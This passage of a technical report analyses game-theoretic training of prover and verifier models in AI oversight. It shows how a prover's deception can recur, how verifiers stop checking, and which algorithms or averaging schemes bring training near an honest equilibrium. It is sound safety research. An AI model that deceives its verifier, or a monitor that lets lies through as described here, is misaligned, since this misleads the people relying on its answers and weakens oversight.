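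Forgetting also breaks the average guarantee. The first prover's deception rate averages about 9.6% over its 52-round cycle. A verifier that always checked would have earned 0.096 per round, while the forgetful verifier earned slightly less than zero. The forgetful verifier's regret per round therefore never shrinks, and the duality gap of the averaged players stays at 0.096 however long training lasts. Slower forgetting helps. At 0.1% per round, the honest stretch grows to 470 rounds and the average deception rate falls to about 1%, although the deceptive stretch still lasts five rounds.

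### Noise, and lines of equilibria

Random noise can have the same effect as forgetting. Cauvin and colleagues prove that, under persistent noise, learners in this family can converge only to pure equilibria. In one of their examples, a game called Entry Deterrence, about half of the noiseless runs settle at states that are not pure, but no run can do so with even slight noise.

The free-checking game has one pure equilibrium, in which the prover is always honest and the verifier always checks. But this equilibrium is not strict, and a noisy training run will not stay there. Once deception is rare, only noise moves the log-odds of checking, so they follow a random walk. The checking rate eventually falls below 50%, and deception again earns the prover more than honesty. This drift requires noise that continues when every answer is honest. If the judge never errs, the game itself produces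 no such noise, because checking and trusting both earn the verifier exactly 0 against an honest prover. A judge who sometimes rejects honest answers would produce it.

Lies can also recur without noise or forgetting. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which one player has a continuum of equilibrium strategies. Its simplest example is an abstract payoff matrix, but it fits a verifier choosing which of two kinds of lie to look for. The verifier earns 1 if it looks for the kind the prover tells, 0 if it looks for the other kind, and 1/4 if the answer is honest. The prover loses what the verifier earns. At equilibrium, the prover is always honest, and the verifier looks for each kind of lie at least 25% of the time.

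Under fictitious play, the verifier never settles on how to split its attention between the two kinds of lie. While the prover is honest, the verifier earns 1/4 whichever kind it looks for, so it has no reason to switch. If it is looking for the first kind, it continues until its average attention to the second falls below 25%. The prover then tells the second kind of lie, and the verifier's losses eventually make it switch to looking for that kind. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the average split kept swinging between 25% and 75%. Moon proves that the average split cannot converge, however the players break ties.

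The proof also implies that the prover will always lie again, however long training runs, although the share of rounds in which it lies shrinks to zero. A checkpoint drawn at random from a long run would therefore very probably be honest.

Moon's theorem requires every equilibrium strategy of the verifier to mix over all the verifier's actions. The free-checking game fails this condition because always checking is an equilibrium strategy, and the game settles under fictitious play. Once the history of play contains a single lie, checking is the verifier's better response from then on. In Moon's game, the prover keeps finding opportunities to lie because the verifier cannot check for both kinds of lie at once.

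The shape of the equilibrium set can also be an obstacle. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, consider continuous, deterministic learning rules that stay put once they reach any equilibrium. If the set of equilibria contains a closed loop, no such rule can make the whole set stable and attract every run to it. The result does not apply to the free-checking game, whose equilibria form a line segment, or to any other zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, because the equilibria of such a game always form a convex set, which has no holes. It could matter for neural networks, whose payoffs are not concave in their weights. Soleymani and colleagues construct a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs and only three parameters per player, in which the local equilibria form a six-edged loop and one isolated point.

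### Keeping checking rewarded

Irving and colleagues did not think the bad cycle was inevitable. They noted that the first AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, trained against a pool of opponents saved at earlier steps, while its successors became stronger without one. So self-play can work without a special defence against cycles. But a Go player needs to punish bad moves in every game, whereas two honest debaters have no lies to expose, so they stop practising the skill that keeps them honest.

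Irving and colleagues also mention opponent pools as a possible but not guaranteed remedy. In the 52-round cycle, about 10% of past provers lie. If half of the training answers came from a pool of all past provers, about 5% of the training answers would be false, and this share would fall as honest checkpoints accumulated.

A more direct remedy is to plant errors so that verifiers have something to find, as in the blockchain schemes that *It Takes Two* describes. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) formalizes the aim by requiring that the verifier profit if and only if it checks honestly, even when the prover is honest with probability above 1 − ε.

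Suppose a developer replaces a share s of the answers in the original check-or-trust game with known errors. The verifier gains 1 for each one it catches and loses 1 for each one it misses. It does better by checking than by trusting whenever more than 20% of all answers are false, whether the errors come from the prover or the developer. If s is above 20%, the verifier does best to check even when the prover never deceives, and honesty is the prover's only best response to constant checking. Honest answers and constant checking therefore form a strict equilibrium. If the verifier loses nothing by checking, any positive s is enough.

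The averaging theorem still holds, because the verifier's payoff from planted errors depends only on its own choices. Subtracting that amount from the prover's payoff would make the game zero-sum again without changing the prover's incentives.

Even a strict incentive to check must be strong enough to offset forgetting. In the free-checking game with an honest prover, the same 1% forgetting, and a verifier that uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, checking settles at about 50% if 10% of answers are planted errors and at about 80% if 25% are. With fewer than 10%, checking falls to a level at which the prover would gain from deception. The planted errors must also resemble the lies that the prover would tell, or the verifier could learn to spot only planted errors.

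No single honest strategy can be strict for a language model, because two wordings of the same honest answer can earn the same verdict. The useful condition therefore applies to sets of strategies. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves that a set of pure strategies, together with all their mixtures, is stable and attracting exactly when any player who leaves the set loses by doing so.

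The free-checking game has no honest set of this kind. Trusting an honest prover does as well as checking it, so the set must include trusting, and the prover then gains by deceiving. With planted errors, the set can consist of all honest answers, however they are worded, together with every way of checking that catches enough lies that the prover gains nothing by lying.

Another way to keep lies in the training data is to give one player the job of telling them. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the prover always argues for "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Anil and colleagues prove convergence for a toy problem in which the prover sees a bit and wants the verifier to output 1. The prover can send the message "1" only when the bit is 1, and "0" only when it is 0, but it may always send an uninformative message instead.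 With a small regularisation term, gradient descent leads the prover to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier to output 1 almost only in response to that message. This holds for reasonable learning rates and any starting point that gives every permitted message positive probability.

The prover in that game never becomes honest, since it still argues for "yes" when the bit is 0. Training settles on a reliable rule for the verifier, so the prover's answers are safe to use only when the verifier checks them. Anil and colleagues warn that deploying such systems before they reach equilibrium could cause unexpected behaviour.

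Later work trains separate helpful and sneaky provers, so that one role can always be honest. But Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage of debate that no player is rewarded for fooling the human. A permanently dishonest role gives up that advantage, and if both roles share one network, the deployed model has practised deception throughout training.

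## Which algorithms guarantee that the final strategy is near equilibrium?

When the only equilibrium of an oversight game is mixed, standard learners circle it, so the last checkpoint can lie anywhere on the orbit. Some modified learning rules spiral inwards instead. In the best-known ones, called "optimistic", the learner assumes the next round's payoffs will equal the latest ones and adjusts its strategy in advance. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the recent interest in last-iterate convergence to attempts to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes.

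In the check-or-trust game, plain gradient steps of size 0.04 increase the squared distance from equilibrium by 1% per step. In optimistic gradient descent-ascent, each player takes twice the current gradient step and subtracts the previous one, which shrinks the squared distance by about 1% per step at the same step size. After a hundred steps, the pair of strategies is about 40% closer to equilibrium. The final prover still deceives on about 20% of its answers, because that is the equilibrium rate, but the developer now knows roughly what the last checkpoint does.

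### Rates for one game and rates for every game

The 1% figure is specific to this game because the speed of convergence depends on the coefficient 2.5 in the prover's payoff term −2.5pq. For a coefficient k and step size η, the distance from equilibrium after T steps is about exp(−k²η²T/2) times the initial distance. The distance shrinks exponentially for any fixed nonzero k, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow if k is small enough.

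A rate that holds for every game must cover the worst k at each T. A small k also shrinks the duality gap, which is roughly proportional to k times the distance to equilibrium. The gap after T steps is therefore proportional to k·exp(−k²η²T/2), which is largest at k = 1/(η√T), where it is of order 1/(η√T). So optimistic gradient descent-ascent converges exponentially in each of these games, but the best rate that holds for all of them is of order T^(−1/2).

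Two groups proved in 2022 that this T^(−1/2) rate holds for the last iterate in every zero-sum matrix game, according to Cai and colleagues' paper on forgetful algorithms. The constant depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. For optimistic multiplicative weights, earlier proofs had given only exponential rates with constants that depend on the game. The table compares the two algorithms using results from Cai and colleagues' paper on best, random and last iterates. These results are for games whose equilibrium uses every action, and δ is the smallest probability of any action at equilibrium.

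| | Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, every game | Optimistic multiplicative weights, every game | Optimistic multiplicative weights, game-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | T^(−1/2) | No rate: can be arbitrarily slow | C·exp(−T/C), with C at least of order exp(1/δ) |
| Random iterate | T^(−1/2) | No faster than 1/log T | T^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2) |
| Best iterate | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/6), for 2×2 games | At least as fast as a random iterate |

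The game-dependent constants can be enormous. If the rarest equilibrium action has a probability of 1%, C is of order e¹⁰⁰ or more, about 10⁴³, and the exponential bound is not useful until training has run for more than C rounds. The random-iterate bound is much better, guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 0.1 after 100 million rounds if its unstated constant is 1.

### A game that defeats optimistic multiplicative weights

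Cai and colleagues prove the negative results with a game that has only two actions per player. Each entry is the row player's loss and the column player's gain. This report adds the labels because the game fits a prover and a verifier.

| | Column 1: verifier trusts | Column 2: verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: prover is honest | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2: prover deceives | 0 | 1 |

In this interpretation, δ is the payoff the verifier loses by checking an honest answer. At equilibrium, the prover deceives with probability δ/(1 + δ), and the verifier trusts slightly less than half of the answers. A small δ makes deception rare, which a designer would want, but it also makes learning slow.

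In this example, δ = 0.01, the step size is 0.1, and both players start at 50%. The figures below are approximate because they come from a continuous-time model of learning.

1. In the first 130 rounds, frequent deception makes checking worthwhile. Trust falls from 50% to about 7%, and deception falls to its equilibrium rate of 1%.
2. Deception then drops below 1%, so trusting becomes the verifier's better action. Its advantage is at most 0.01 per round, however, and trust takes about 2,500 rounds to climb back to 50%. Throughout this time honesty earns the prover more than deception, by up to 0.4 per round. The algorithm adds all of this to honesty's running total, and the probability of deceiving falls to around 10⁻³⁰.
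3. Once trust passes 50%, deception would earn more than honesty. But the prover's running total still favours honesty so strongly that another 2,500 rounds must pass before deception returns. The verifier meanwhile sees almost no lies and keeps trusting more, until it trusts about 90% of answers.
4. Deception finally rises to about half of all answers, checking recovers, and a slightly smaller loop begins.

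During the second stage, the duality gap is at most about 0.01. In the third stage it grows to about 0.4 and stays above 0.1 for about 2,000 consecutive rounds. Halving δ roughly doubles the length of both stages, so for any training length there is a game in which the last checkpoint falls in the stretch where the gap is above 0.1. Therefore, no last-iterate convergence rate holds for every game.

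The same block of rounds is also a problem when the checkpoint is drawn at random. Cai and colleagues show that the block begins after at most order (1/δ)·log(1/δ) rounds and lasts for order 1/δ rounds. A checkpoint drawn uniformly from the run up to the end of the block therefore falls in the block with probability at least order 1/log(1/δ).

The best checkpoint does better because the run passes close to equilibrium early. In any 2×2 game with a fully mixed equilibrium, some early checkpoint has a gap of order δ. This checkpoint is good when δ is small, and the game-dependent bound for a random iterate is good when δ is large. At the worst value of δ, the better of these two bounds is T^(−1/6). In the example, most checkpoints in the second stage are good, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

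The gap can be large even when the prover is honest. In the bad block, the prover is more honest than at equilibrium, and the gap comes from a verifier that has almost stopped checking. A developer who deployed only the prover from this block would get honest answers, but the verifier, if deployed as a monitor, would let through nine lies in ten. The prover deceives on more than 10% of its answers for only about 3% of the loop.

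### Why gradient methods recover faster

A gradient learner stores only its current strategy, not a running total. That strategy cannot be more than 100% honest, so any further advantage for honesty is lost. When trust passes 50%, the next gradient step therefore moves the prover towards deception, which gives the verifier the signal it needs to stop relaxing.

Cai and colleagues prove that the slow behaviour affects a broad class of optimistic learners that accumulate past payoffs, whatever standard penalty they use against extreme strategies. They conjecture that shrinking the step size would not help. In their simulations with adaptive step sizes, the loops became smaller but took longer to complete.

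The paper also connects the result to poker programs, many of which use regret matching. This method plays each action with probability proportional to how much better that action would have done so far. A variant that resets negative regret totals to zero performs far better in practice, even though its regret guarantees are similar. The reset has the same effect as the boundary does for a gradient learner.

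The order of updates can also decide whether regret matching converges. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that makes half the usual optimistic adjustment. When the players take turns, its strategies converge to a single equilibrium, and the best iterate reaches a gap of order T^(−1/2). When they update simultaneously, it stays a fixed distance from equilibrium in one explicit game. Language-model training often alternates between players too, but these proofs cover only games with finite payoff tables.

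Low regret is not necessary for last-iterate convergence. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyse a form of multiplicative weights that first takes a very large trial step, close to a best response, and then a small real step against the opponent's trial strategy. They prove that it is not a no-regret algorithm, but that its duality gap shrinks exponentially when the equilibrium is unique, with constants that depend on the game. A different approach had already achieved a rate of 1/T, although they call T^(−1/2) the best rate available for every game.

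### Playing the running average

Cai and colleagues introduced a reduction called A2L in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. It turns the average strategies of any learning algorithm into the last strategies of a new one. Each player runs the original algorithm privately and plays the average of all the strategies it has produced so far, rather than the latest one, xₜ.

The difficulty is that the private algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's private strategy, which the opponent never plays. Linearity solves this problem. If uₖ lists the payoffs of all actions against the opponent's private strategy in round k, the payoffs against the opponent's running average in round t are

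ūₜ = (u₁ + … + uₜ)/t.

The player observes ūₜ and has already worked out the earlier terms, so it can recover the missing one by subtraction:

uₜ = t·ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

Each private algorithm therefore receives the same payoffs and produces the same strategies as it would in ordinary play. Neither player needs to see the other's strategy or share randomness.

As a small example, suppose the verifier's private checking rates are those in the four-checkpoint loop from the check-or-trust game. The prover sees what deception would earn against the averaged rate and recovers what deception would have earned against the private rate.

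| Round | Private checking rate | Checking rate played | Observed payoff of deceiving | Recovered payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 23.3% | 0.533 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 0.2 | −0.8 |

In round 4, for instance, the prover computes 4 × 0.2 − (0 + 0.8 + 0.8) = −0.8. By then the verifier is playing its equilibrium rate of 40%, and the prover's averaged deception rate is 20%. The private strategies can keep looping forever, but the strategies the players use change less and less.

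Cai and colleagues apply the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights, whose average has a gap of order (log d)/T when each player has d actions. The new algorithm's last iterate converges at the same rate. Earlier methods also reached 1/T, but with constants that grew polynomially in d. With the largest step size the theorem allows, the bound is about 2.8/T for two players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. After 5,000 rounds of the hard game above, this guarantees a gap below 0.0006, while ordinary optimistic multiplicative weights can still have a gap of about 0.4.

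If the last-iterate gap were small enough, the honesty theorem for prover-estimator debate would apply directly to the final checkpoint. A2L would need no more rounds to reach such a gap than the average does, about 18 million in the earlier example, but like the average, it is impractical with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses.

A2L also relies on the opponent using it. If the opponent plays differently, the subtraction no longer recovers the payoffs of any real strategy. Cai and colleagues suggest that each player track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if that regret grows faster than it should.

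### Every step or a fixed horizon

The A2L bound holds at every step, so training can stop at any time. Some other last-iterate guarantees hold only at a horizon T chosen in advance. One common method adds a penalty that pulls both players towards random play, which makes the modified game easy to solve. The method sets the penalty's strength according to T. The final strategy's gap is of order (log T)/T, but earlier checkpoints have no guarantee.

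Cai and colleagues point out that a fixed-horizon guarantee is trivial to get. A player could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of its strategies in round T. This "last iterate" is near equilibrium, but the algorithm may have cycled throughout the first T − 1 rounds.

Gradually weakening the penalty gives a guarantee at every step, but at the slower rate of T^(−1/4). Cai and colleagues found a gap in a published proof of a faster rate for restarting with a longer horizon each time. The claimed rate held only at some steps.

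A developer who plans the length of a run and deploys only its final checkpoint needs only a fixed-horizon guarantee. A guarantee that holds at every step matters if training may stop early or if the model is in use while it learns. It also limits how much regret accumulates during training. If the gap at each round t is of order (log d)/t, a player's dynamic regret over T rounds is only of order log d · log T, because the sum of 1/t grows like log T.

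### When players see only the payoff they received

A language model in training usually receives a reward only for the answer it gave, which game theorists call bandit feedback. This makes the subtraction in A2L fragile, because it multiplies any error in the observed average by t. In round 1,000, an error of 0.01 in ūₜ can become an error of 10 in uₜ.

In phase t, the bandit version of A2L holds the averaged strategy fixed for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴ while it estimates the payoffs. It also mixes in a little random exploration so that every action gets tried. After m phases, the gap is of order 1/m, but the run has used order m⁵ rounds. The last-iterate rate after T rounds is therefore T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that grows as d^(1/5). The best earlier high-probability rate was T^(−1/8).

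*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) showed that a much faster rate is impossible if players cannot see each other's actions. As the verifier's strategy approaches equilibrium, the difference between what honesty and deception earn the prover shrinks to zero, so the prover can learn less from its payoffs about which to choose.

The argument uses two games that differ by a small amount ε, and one player has to find out which one it is playing. If the opponent is at distance sₜ from its equilibrium strategy in round t, the player gains information of order (sₜε)² in that round, and it needs a total of about 1 to tell the games apart. If the opponent stays a constant distance away, the total over T rounds is about Tε², so the player can detect differences as small as T^(−1/2). If the opponent must also converge, say with sₜ = t^(−1/4), the total is about √T·ε², and the smallest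 detectable difference is T^(−1/4). If the opponent converged faster, the player would gain even less information.

The average can still reach T^(−1/2) under the same feedback, because the players are free to experiment. The last iterate can converge no faster than T^(−1/4) with high probability, or T^(−1/3) in expectation. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the T^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors, works at every step and needs no coordination. The algorithm heavily penalises very small probabilities, which keeps the payoff estimates stable. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the phases of A2L to general convex strategy sets and obtains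 the same rate.

Debaters, however, can read each other's arguments. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proves that seeing the opponent's action restores the T^(−1/2) rate for the last iterate. In its algorithm, each player estimates the whole payoff table and solves the estimated game, with a penalty that keeps every action in use. Each player repeats this only when the number of rounds has doubled, so a million rounds require about 20 updates.

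The proof was hard because measuring how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium requires sampling the best responses to it, which may themselves be bad strategies. Hait and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two simulated security games. The players had 61 and 21 actions in the first game, and 39 and 35 in the second. Over ten million rounds, the algorithm had a smaller gap than five alternatives, including the bandit version of A2L.

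The table shows how much these exponents matter. The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Last-iterate result under bandit feedback | Sees opponent's actions? | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best high-probability rate before A2L | No | T^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| A2L, 2025 | No | T^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Log-barrier method, April 2026 | No | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
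| Estimated-game method, May 2026 | Yes | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

The number of actions, d, matters for language models. The bound of Hait and colleagues grows as d². *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to √(d/t) at every round t, which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, even this bound stays above 1 until t exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A player that knows nothing about how responses are related has to try a large share of them. Trained models generalise from one response to similar ones, but none of these theorems accounts for that.

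### How far the theorems reach

The A2L reduction requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, so it does not apply directly to a network's weights. Each player must also be able to compute and play the running average of its strategies. This is easy when a strategy is a short list of probabilities, but Fiegel and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to average policies represented by neural networks.

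Optimistic gradient descent-ascent involves no averaging, and its T^(−1/2) bound extends to payoffs that are concave in a player's own strategy and convex in the opponent's. The payoffs of neural networks generally do not have this shape in the weights. A developer can apply the optimistic update to a network's weights, but the bound does not cover the result.

### Last-iterate methods for language models

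Researchers have tried last-iterate methods on language models mainly in preference games. Munos and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. Standard methods assign each answer a single score, which cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The game can represent such preferences, but its equilibrium may then be mixed, and ordinary self-play can cycle.

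A common remedy is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each policy and a reference model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that its last iterate converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for each response, and it does not extend to neural networks. Each update takes two consecutive iterations. In experiments, EGPO outperformed existing methods.

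The penalised equilibrium can also differ from the original one. In the check-or-trust game, suppose each player's payoff is reduced by 0.1 times their divergence from a 50% strategy. The new equilibrium has about 19% deception and 46% checking. A last checkpoint that reached this equilibrium exactly would still have a duality gap of about 0.035 in the original game.

Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that optimistic multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium of the original game without a regularization penalty. Convergence is exponential after an initial phase, at a rate that depends on the game. The result requires an equilibrium in which every response has positive probability. This is implausible when the responses are all the strings a language model could produce, because a judge would prefer almost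 any sensible answer to gibberish. Their experiments with tabular and neural policies support the method, but the theorem does not guarantee the neural results.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to real training because it analyses policies with adjustable parameters. It proves last-iterate convergence with high probability for a simple self-play policy gradient, but the analysis suggests that this method may be unstable. A second algorithm, which also has a last-iterate guarantee, adds a proximal step that solves a sequence of easier games, each keeping the policy close to its previous version. The language-model experiments show that a more practical variant, Nash Prox, performs well in post-training. Measuring how much a newly trained opponent could gain against the final model would give stronger evidence that the model is near equilibrium.

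All of these methods still need information about the payoffs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that much of the theory ignores the effort needed to have a judge compare answers. It adds a policy that searches for informative comparisons, and reports benefits in theory and in language-model experiments. In an oversight game, the equivalent would be to search for lies that the current verifier misses. However, a preference game has no separate verifier, and its equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats according to the judge. If the judge prefers a persuasive falsehood, a last-iterate guarantee only ensures that the final model learns to give that falsehood.

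## Can the average over training itself be deployed?

The last-iterate theorems do not cover neural networks, so a developer might try to deploy the average. Poker programmers have long faced the same choice. Most strong poker programs learn by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies regret matching separately at every decision point. In two-player zero-sum games, CFR's average strategy converges to equilibrium, but in most versions the latest strategy does not.

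### Drawing a stored checkpoint

The most direct way to play the average is to keep the checkpoints and pick one at random. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) does this for poker. The program saves its network after every iteration, draws one of the saved networks at the start of each game and uses it until the game ends. Steinberger proves that if the saved networks are accurate, this method reproduces the average exactly. An opponent who sees only the play cannot distinguish it from computing the average's probabilities at every move.

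The program must keep the same checkpoint for the whole game. Suppose checkpoint A makes a false claim in 50% of debates and always defends it when challenged, while checkpoint B makes one in 1% of debates and always retracts it. If each plays half of the debates, 50 of every 51 false claims come from A, so the averaged strategy defends about 98% of false claims. If the program instead drew a new checkpoint at each turn, it would defend 50% of them, and the averaging theorem would not apply.

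Each draw of a checkpoint should also cover no more than one game of the kind the models trained on. In the check-or-trust loop, each answer is a separate game, and the four checkpoints deceive on 0%, 0%, 50% and 30% of answers. If one checkpoint handles a whole conversation and its first answer is a lie, it must be the third or fourth checkpoint, and the chance of a lie on the next answer rises from 20% to 42.5%. After an honest first answer, the chance falls to about 14%. A verifier who learns whether the first answer was a lie can check the second answer if it was and trust it otherwise, which cuts the verifier's expected loss on that answer from 0.2 to about 0.09. Drawing a new checkpoint for each answer would remove this advantage.

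Steinberger's poker networks each had fewer than 100,000 parameters, so 25,000 of them would fill only 10 gigabytes. *DREAM* (2020), which presents a related poker algorithm, treats the disk space as a minor concern. But a language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 200 terabytes. Keeping many of them loaded and ready to run would probably cost far more than the disks.

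A developer could keep only some of the checkpoints. Chen and colleagues point out that a player who mixes only a few responses can represent and sample the mixture efficiently, even when there are 2ⁿ possible responses. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that a subset of saved networks may still play well. But when Steinberger kept random subsets of up to 1,000 networks in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, exploitability levelled off and oscillated.

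Sampling error is a likely cause. A mixture of K random checkpoints differs from the full average by an amount of order 1/√K, however long training lasts. This is often accurate enough for error rates. Deception rates in the check-or-trust loop have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the mean of 100 random checkpoints from a long run of such loops would typically fall within about two points of the full average of 20%. Meeting a tolerance on the duality gap can take far more checkpoints. If the constant multiplying 1/√K is 1, the tolerance of 0.000039 from the prover-estimator example would require about 650 million.

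A cheaper option is to draw one checkpoint and deploy it to everyone. The expected number of errors is the same as with a separate draw for each user, but the errors occur together. Suppose a million users each ask one question. With separate draws, the loop's checkpoints give about 200,000 deceptive answers, with a standard deviation of 400. With one draw for everyone, there is a 50% chance of no deceptive answers, a 25% chance of about 300,000 and a 25% chance of about 500,000.

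A single draw is sometimes safer than separate draws. If one checkpoint in 1,000 would do something disastrous, a single draw avoids it with 99.9% probability. With separate draws, that checkpoint would handle about 1,000 of the million conversations. Separate draws help when harm adds up gradually, but a single draw is better when one bad conversation is enough to cause a disaster.

### Training a network to imitate past play

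A single network can replace the whole collection of checkpoints if it learns to imitate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, in which each player has two networks. The first learns a best response to the opponents' past behaviour. The second learns to predict the first network's moves over the whole run, so its output approximates the player's average strategy. The training data come from complete games, so each checkpoint's moves in a given situation appear in proportion to how often it reached that situation. In the example of the false claims, the second network would learn to defend 98% of them.

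The memory of past play must cover the whole run evenly. Heinrich and Silver use reservoir sampling, which stores a fixed number of examples and gives every past example the same chance of being kept. When they kept only a window of recent behaviour, training on Leduc hold'em diverged. A memory that favoured recent examples less strongly gave noisy results.

Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR algorithm also relies on imitation. It trains a final network on samples of the strategies from all iterations. Steinberger compared this network with random draws from the same run in a larger poker game. The two methods' action probabilities differed by a total of 0.012 on average at the first decision, and by 0.175 after five player actions. The random draws also won the head-to-head matches. Errors at late decisions would matter in a debate, because the human judges only the last claim.

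Imitation can also slow learning. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in Matching Pennies, a coin game with two actions per player, ordinary fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while the neural version needed more than 3,000. But the approach is still in use. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) trains a separate network on a reservoir of past strategies.

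The imitator has the same guarantee as the average, weakened by an amount that depends on the imitation error. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the average give to any set of conversations. The imitator's error rate is then at most ε higher than the average's. With payoffs between −1 and 1, its expected payoff against a given opponent can be up to 2ε lower. If ε is 1%, a 5% error rate would rise to at most 6%, but the expected payoff could fall by as much as 0.02, which is about 500 times the tolerance in the prover-estimator example.

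In poker, imitation took more storage than keeping all the saved networks. In Steinberger's larger game, the networks took up 120 megabytes in total, while each player's memory of past strategies, used for imitation, took up about 25 gigabytes. For a large language model, imitation would probably take fewer resources than keeping all the saved networks, because an imitator needs no more compute to run than any other single model.

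### Averaging the weights

Averaging the checkpoints' weights also produces a single model, with no extra training. The usual method is an exponential moving average. After each training step, the averaged copy might keep 99% of its old value and take 1% from the current weights.

The averaging theorem concerns probabilities, however, and a network's probabilities are not linear in its weights. Suppose a prover has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and deceives with probability w₁w₂:

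- Checkpoints (1, 0) and (0, 1) never deceive.
- Their average, (½, ½), deceives on 25% of answers.

Averaging weights can also remove deception. Checkpoints (1, 1) and (−1, −1) always deceive, but their average, (0, 0), never does. The average guarantee therefore does not apply to averaged weights. One reason Cai and colleagues give for studying algorithms whose individual iterates converge is that averaging the iterates is not an option in nonconvex problems.

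The mismatch is much smaller when the checkpoints are close together. Checkpoints (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) each deceive on 20% of answers, and their average deceives on 20.25%. In this example, the mismatch grows with the square of the distance between the checkpoints.

A moving average can therefore smooth out a short cycle. Suppose the players in the check-or-trust game adjust their deception and checking rates directly, taking turns to make gradient steps of size 0.04. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If deception swings between 0 and 40%, the 99% moving average swings only between about 18% and 22%. If a cycle took 6,300 steps, the same average would swing almost as widely as deception itself. A slower average would smooth the longer cycle, but in a neural network it would also combine checkpoints that are further apart, which worsens the mismatch.

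Weight averaging has helped in adversarial training. Developers of generative adversarial networks commonly produce images with a moving average of the generator's weights, which smooths out fluctuations late in training. Some reinforcement-learning methods use a slowly moving copy of a network as a steadier training target. Better images and more stable training are weak evidence that an averaged prover would be near equilibrium.

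### Playing the average during training

In the A2L reduction of Cai and colleagues, each player already plays the running average during training. With neural networks, each player would still need one of the methods above to compute that average. Neural fictitious self-play comes close to playing the average throughout. In Heinrich and Silver's Leduc experiments, each player used its averaging network in about 90% of training games and its best-response network in the rest, to supply new behaviour for the averaging network to imitate.

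Training against old checkpoints does not have the same effect as deploying the average. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how developers draw opponents at random from earlier versions to approximate the opponent's average strategy. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, includes a variant in which the current policy plays itself in 80% of games. In the rest, it plays stored snapshots, more often those it tends to lose to.

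These methods put the average into the pool of opponents, but the model that training produces is a response to that pool. If the stored verifiers in the check-or-trust game check 39% of answers on average, the prover's best response is to deceive on every answer. With neural fictitious self-play, a developer who wants the average must therefore deploy the averaging network without the best-response network.

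### What poker programs play

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL, a poker program. During a game, ReBeL runs many iterations of CFR on the next part of the game, picks one at random and plays its strategy. In the paper's example, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays rock 40% of the time, so the program may output "always rock" as long as it does so with 40% probability.

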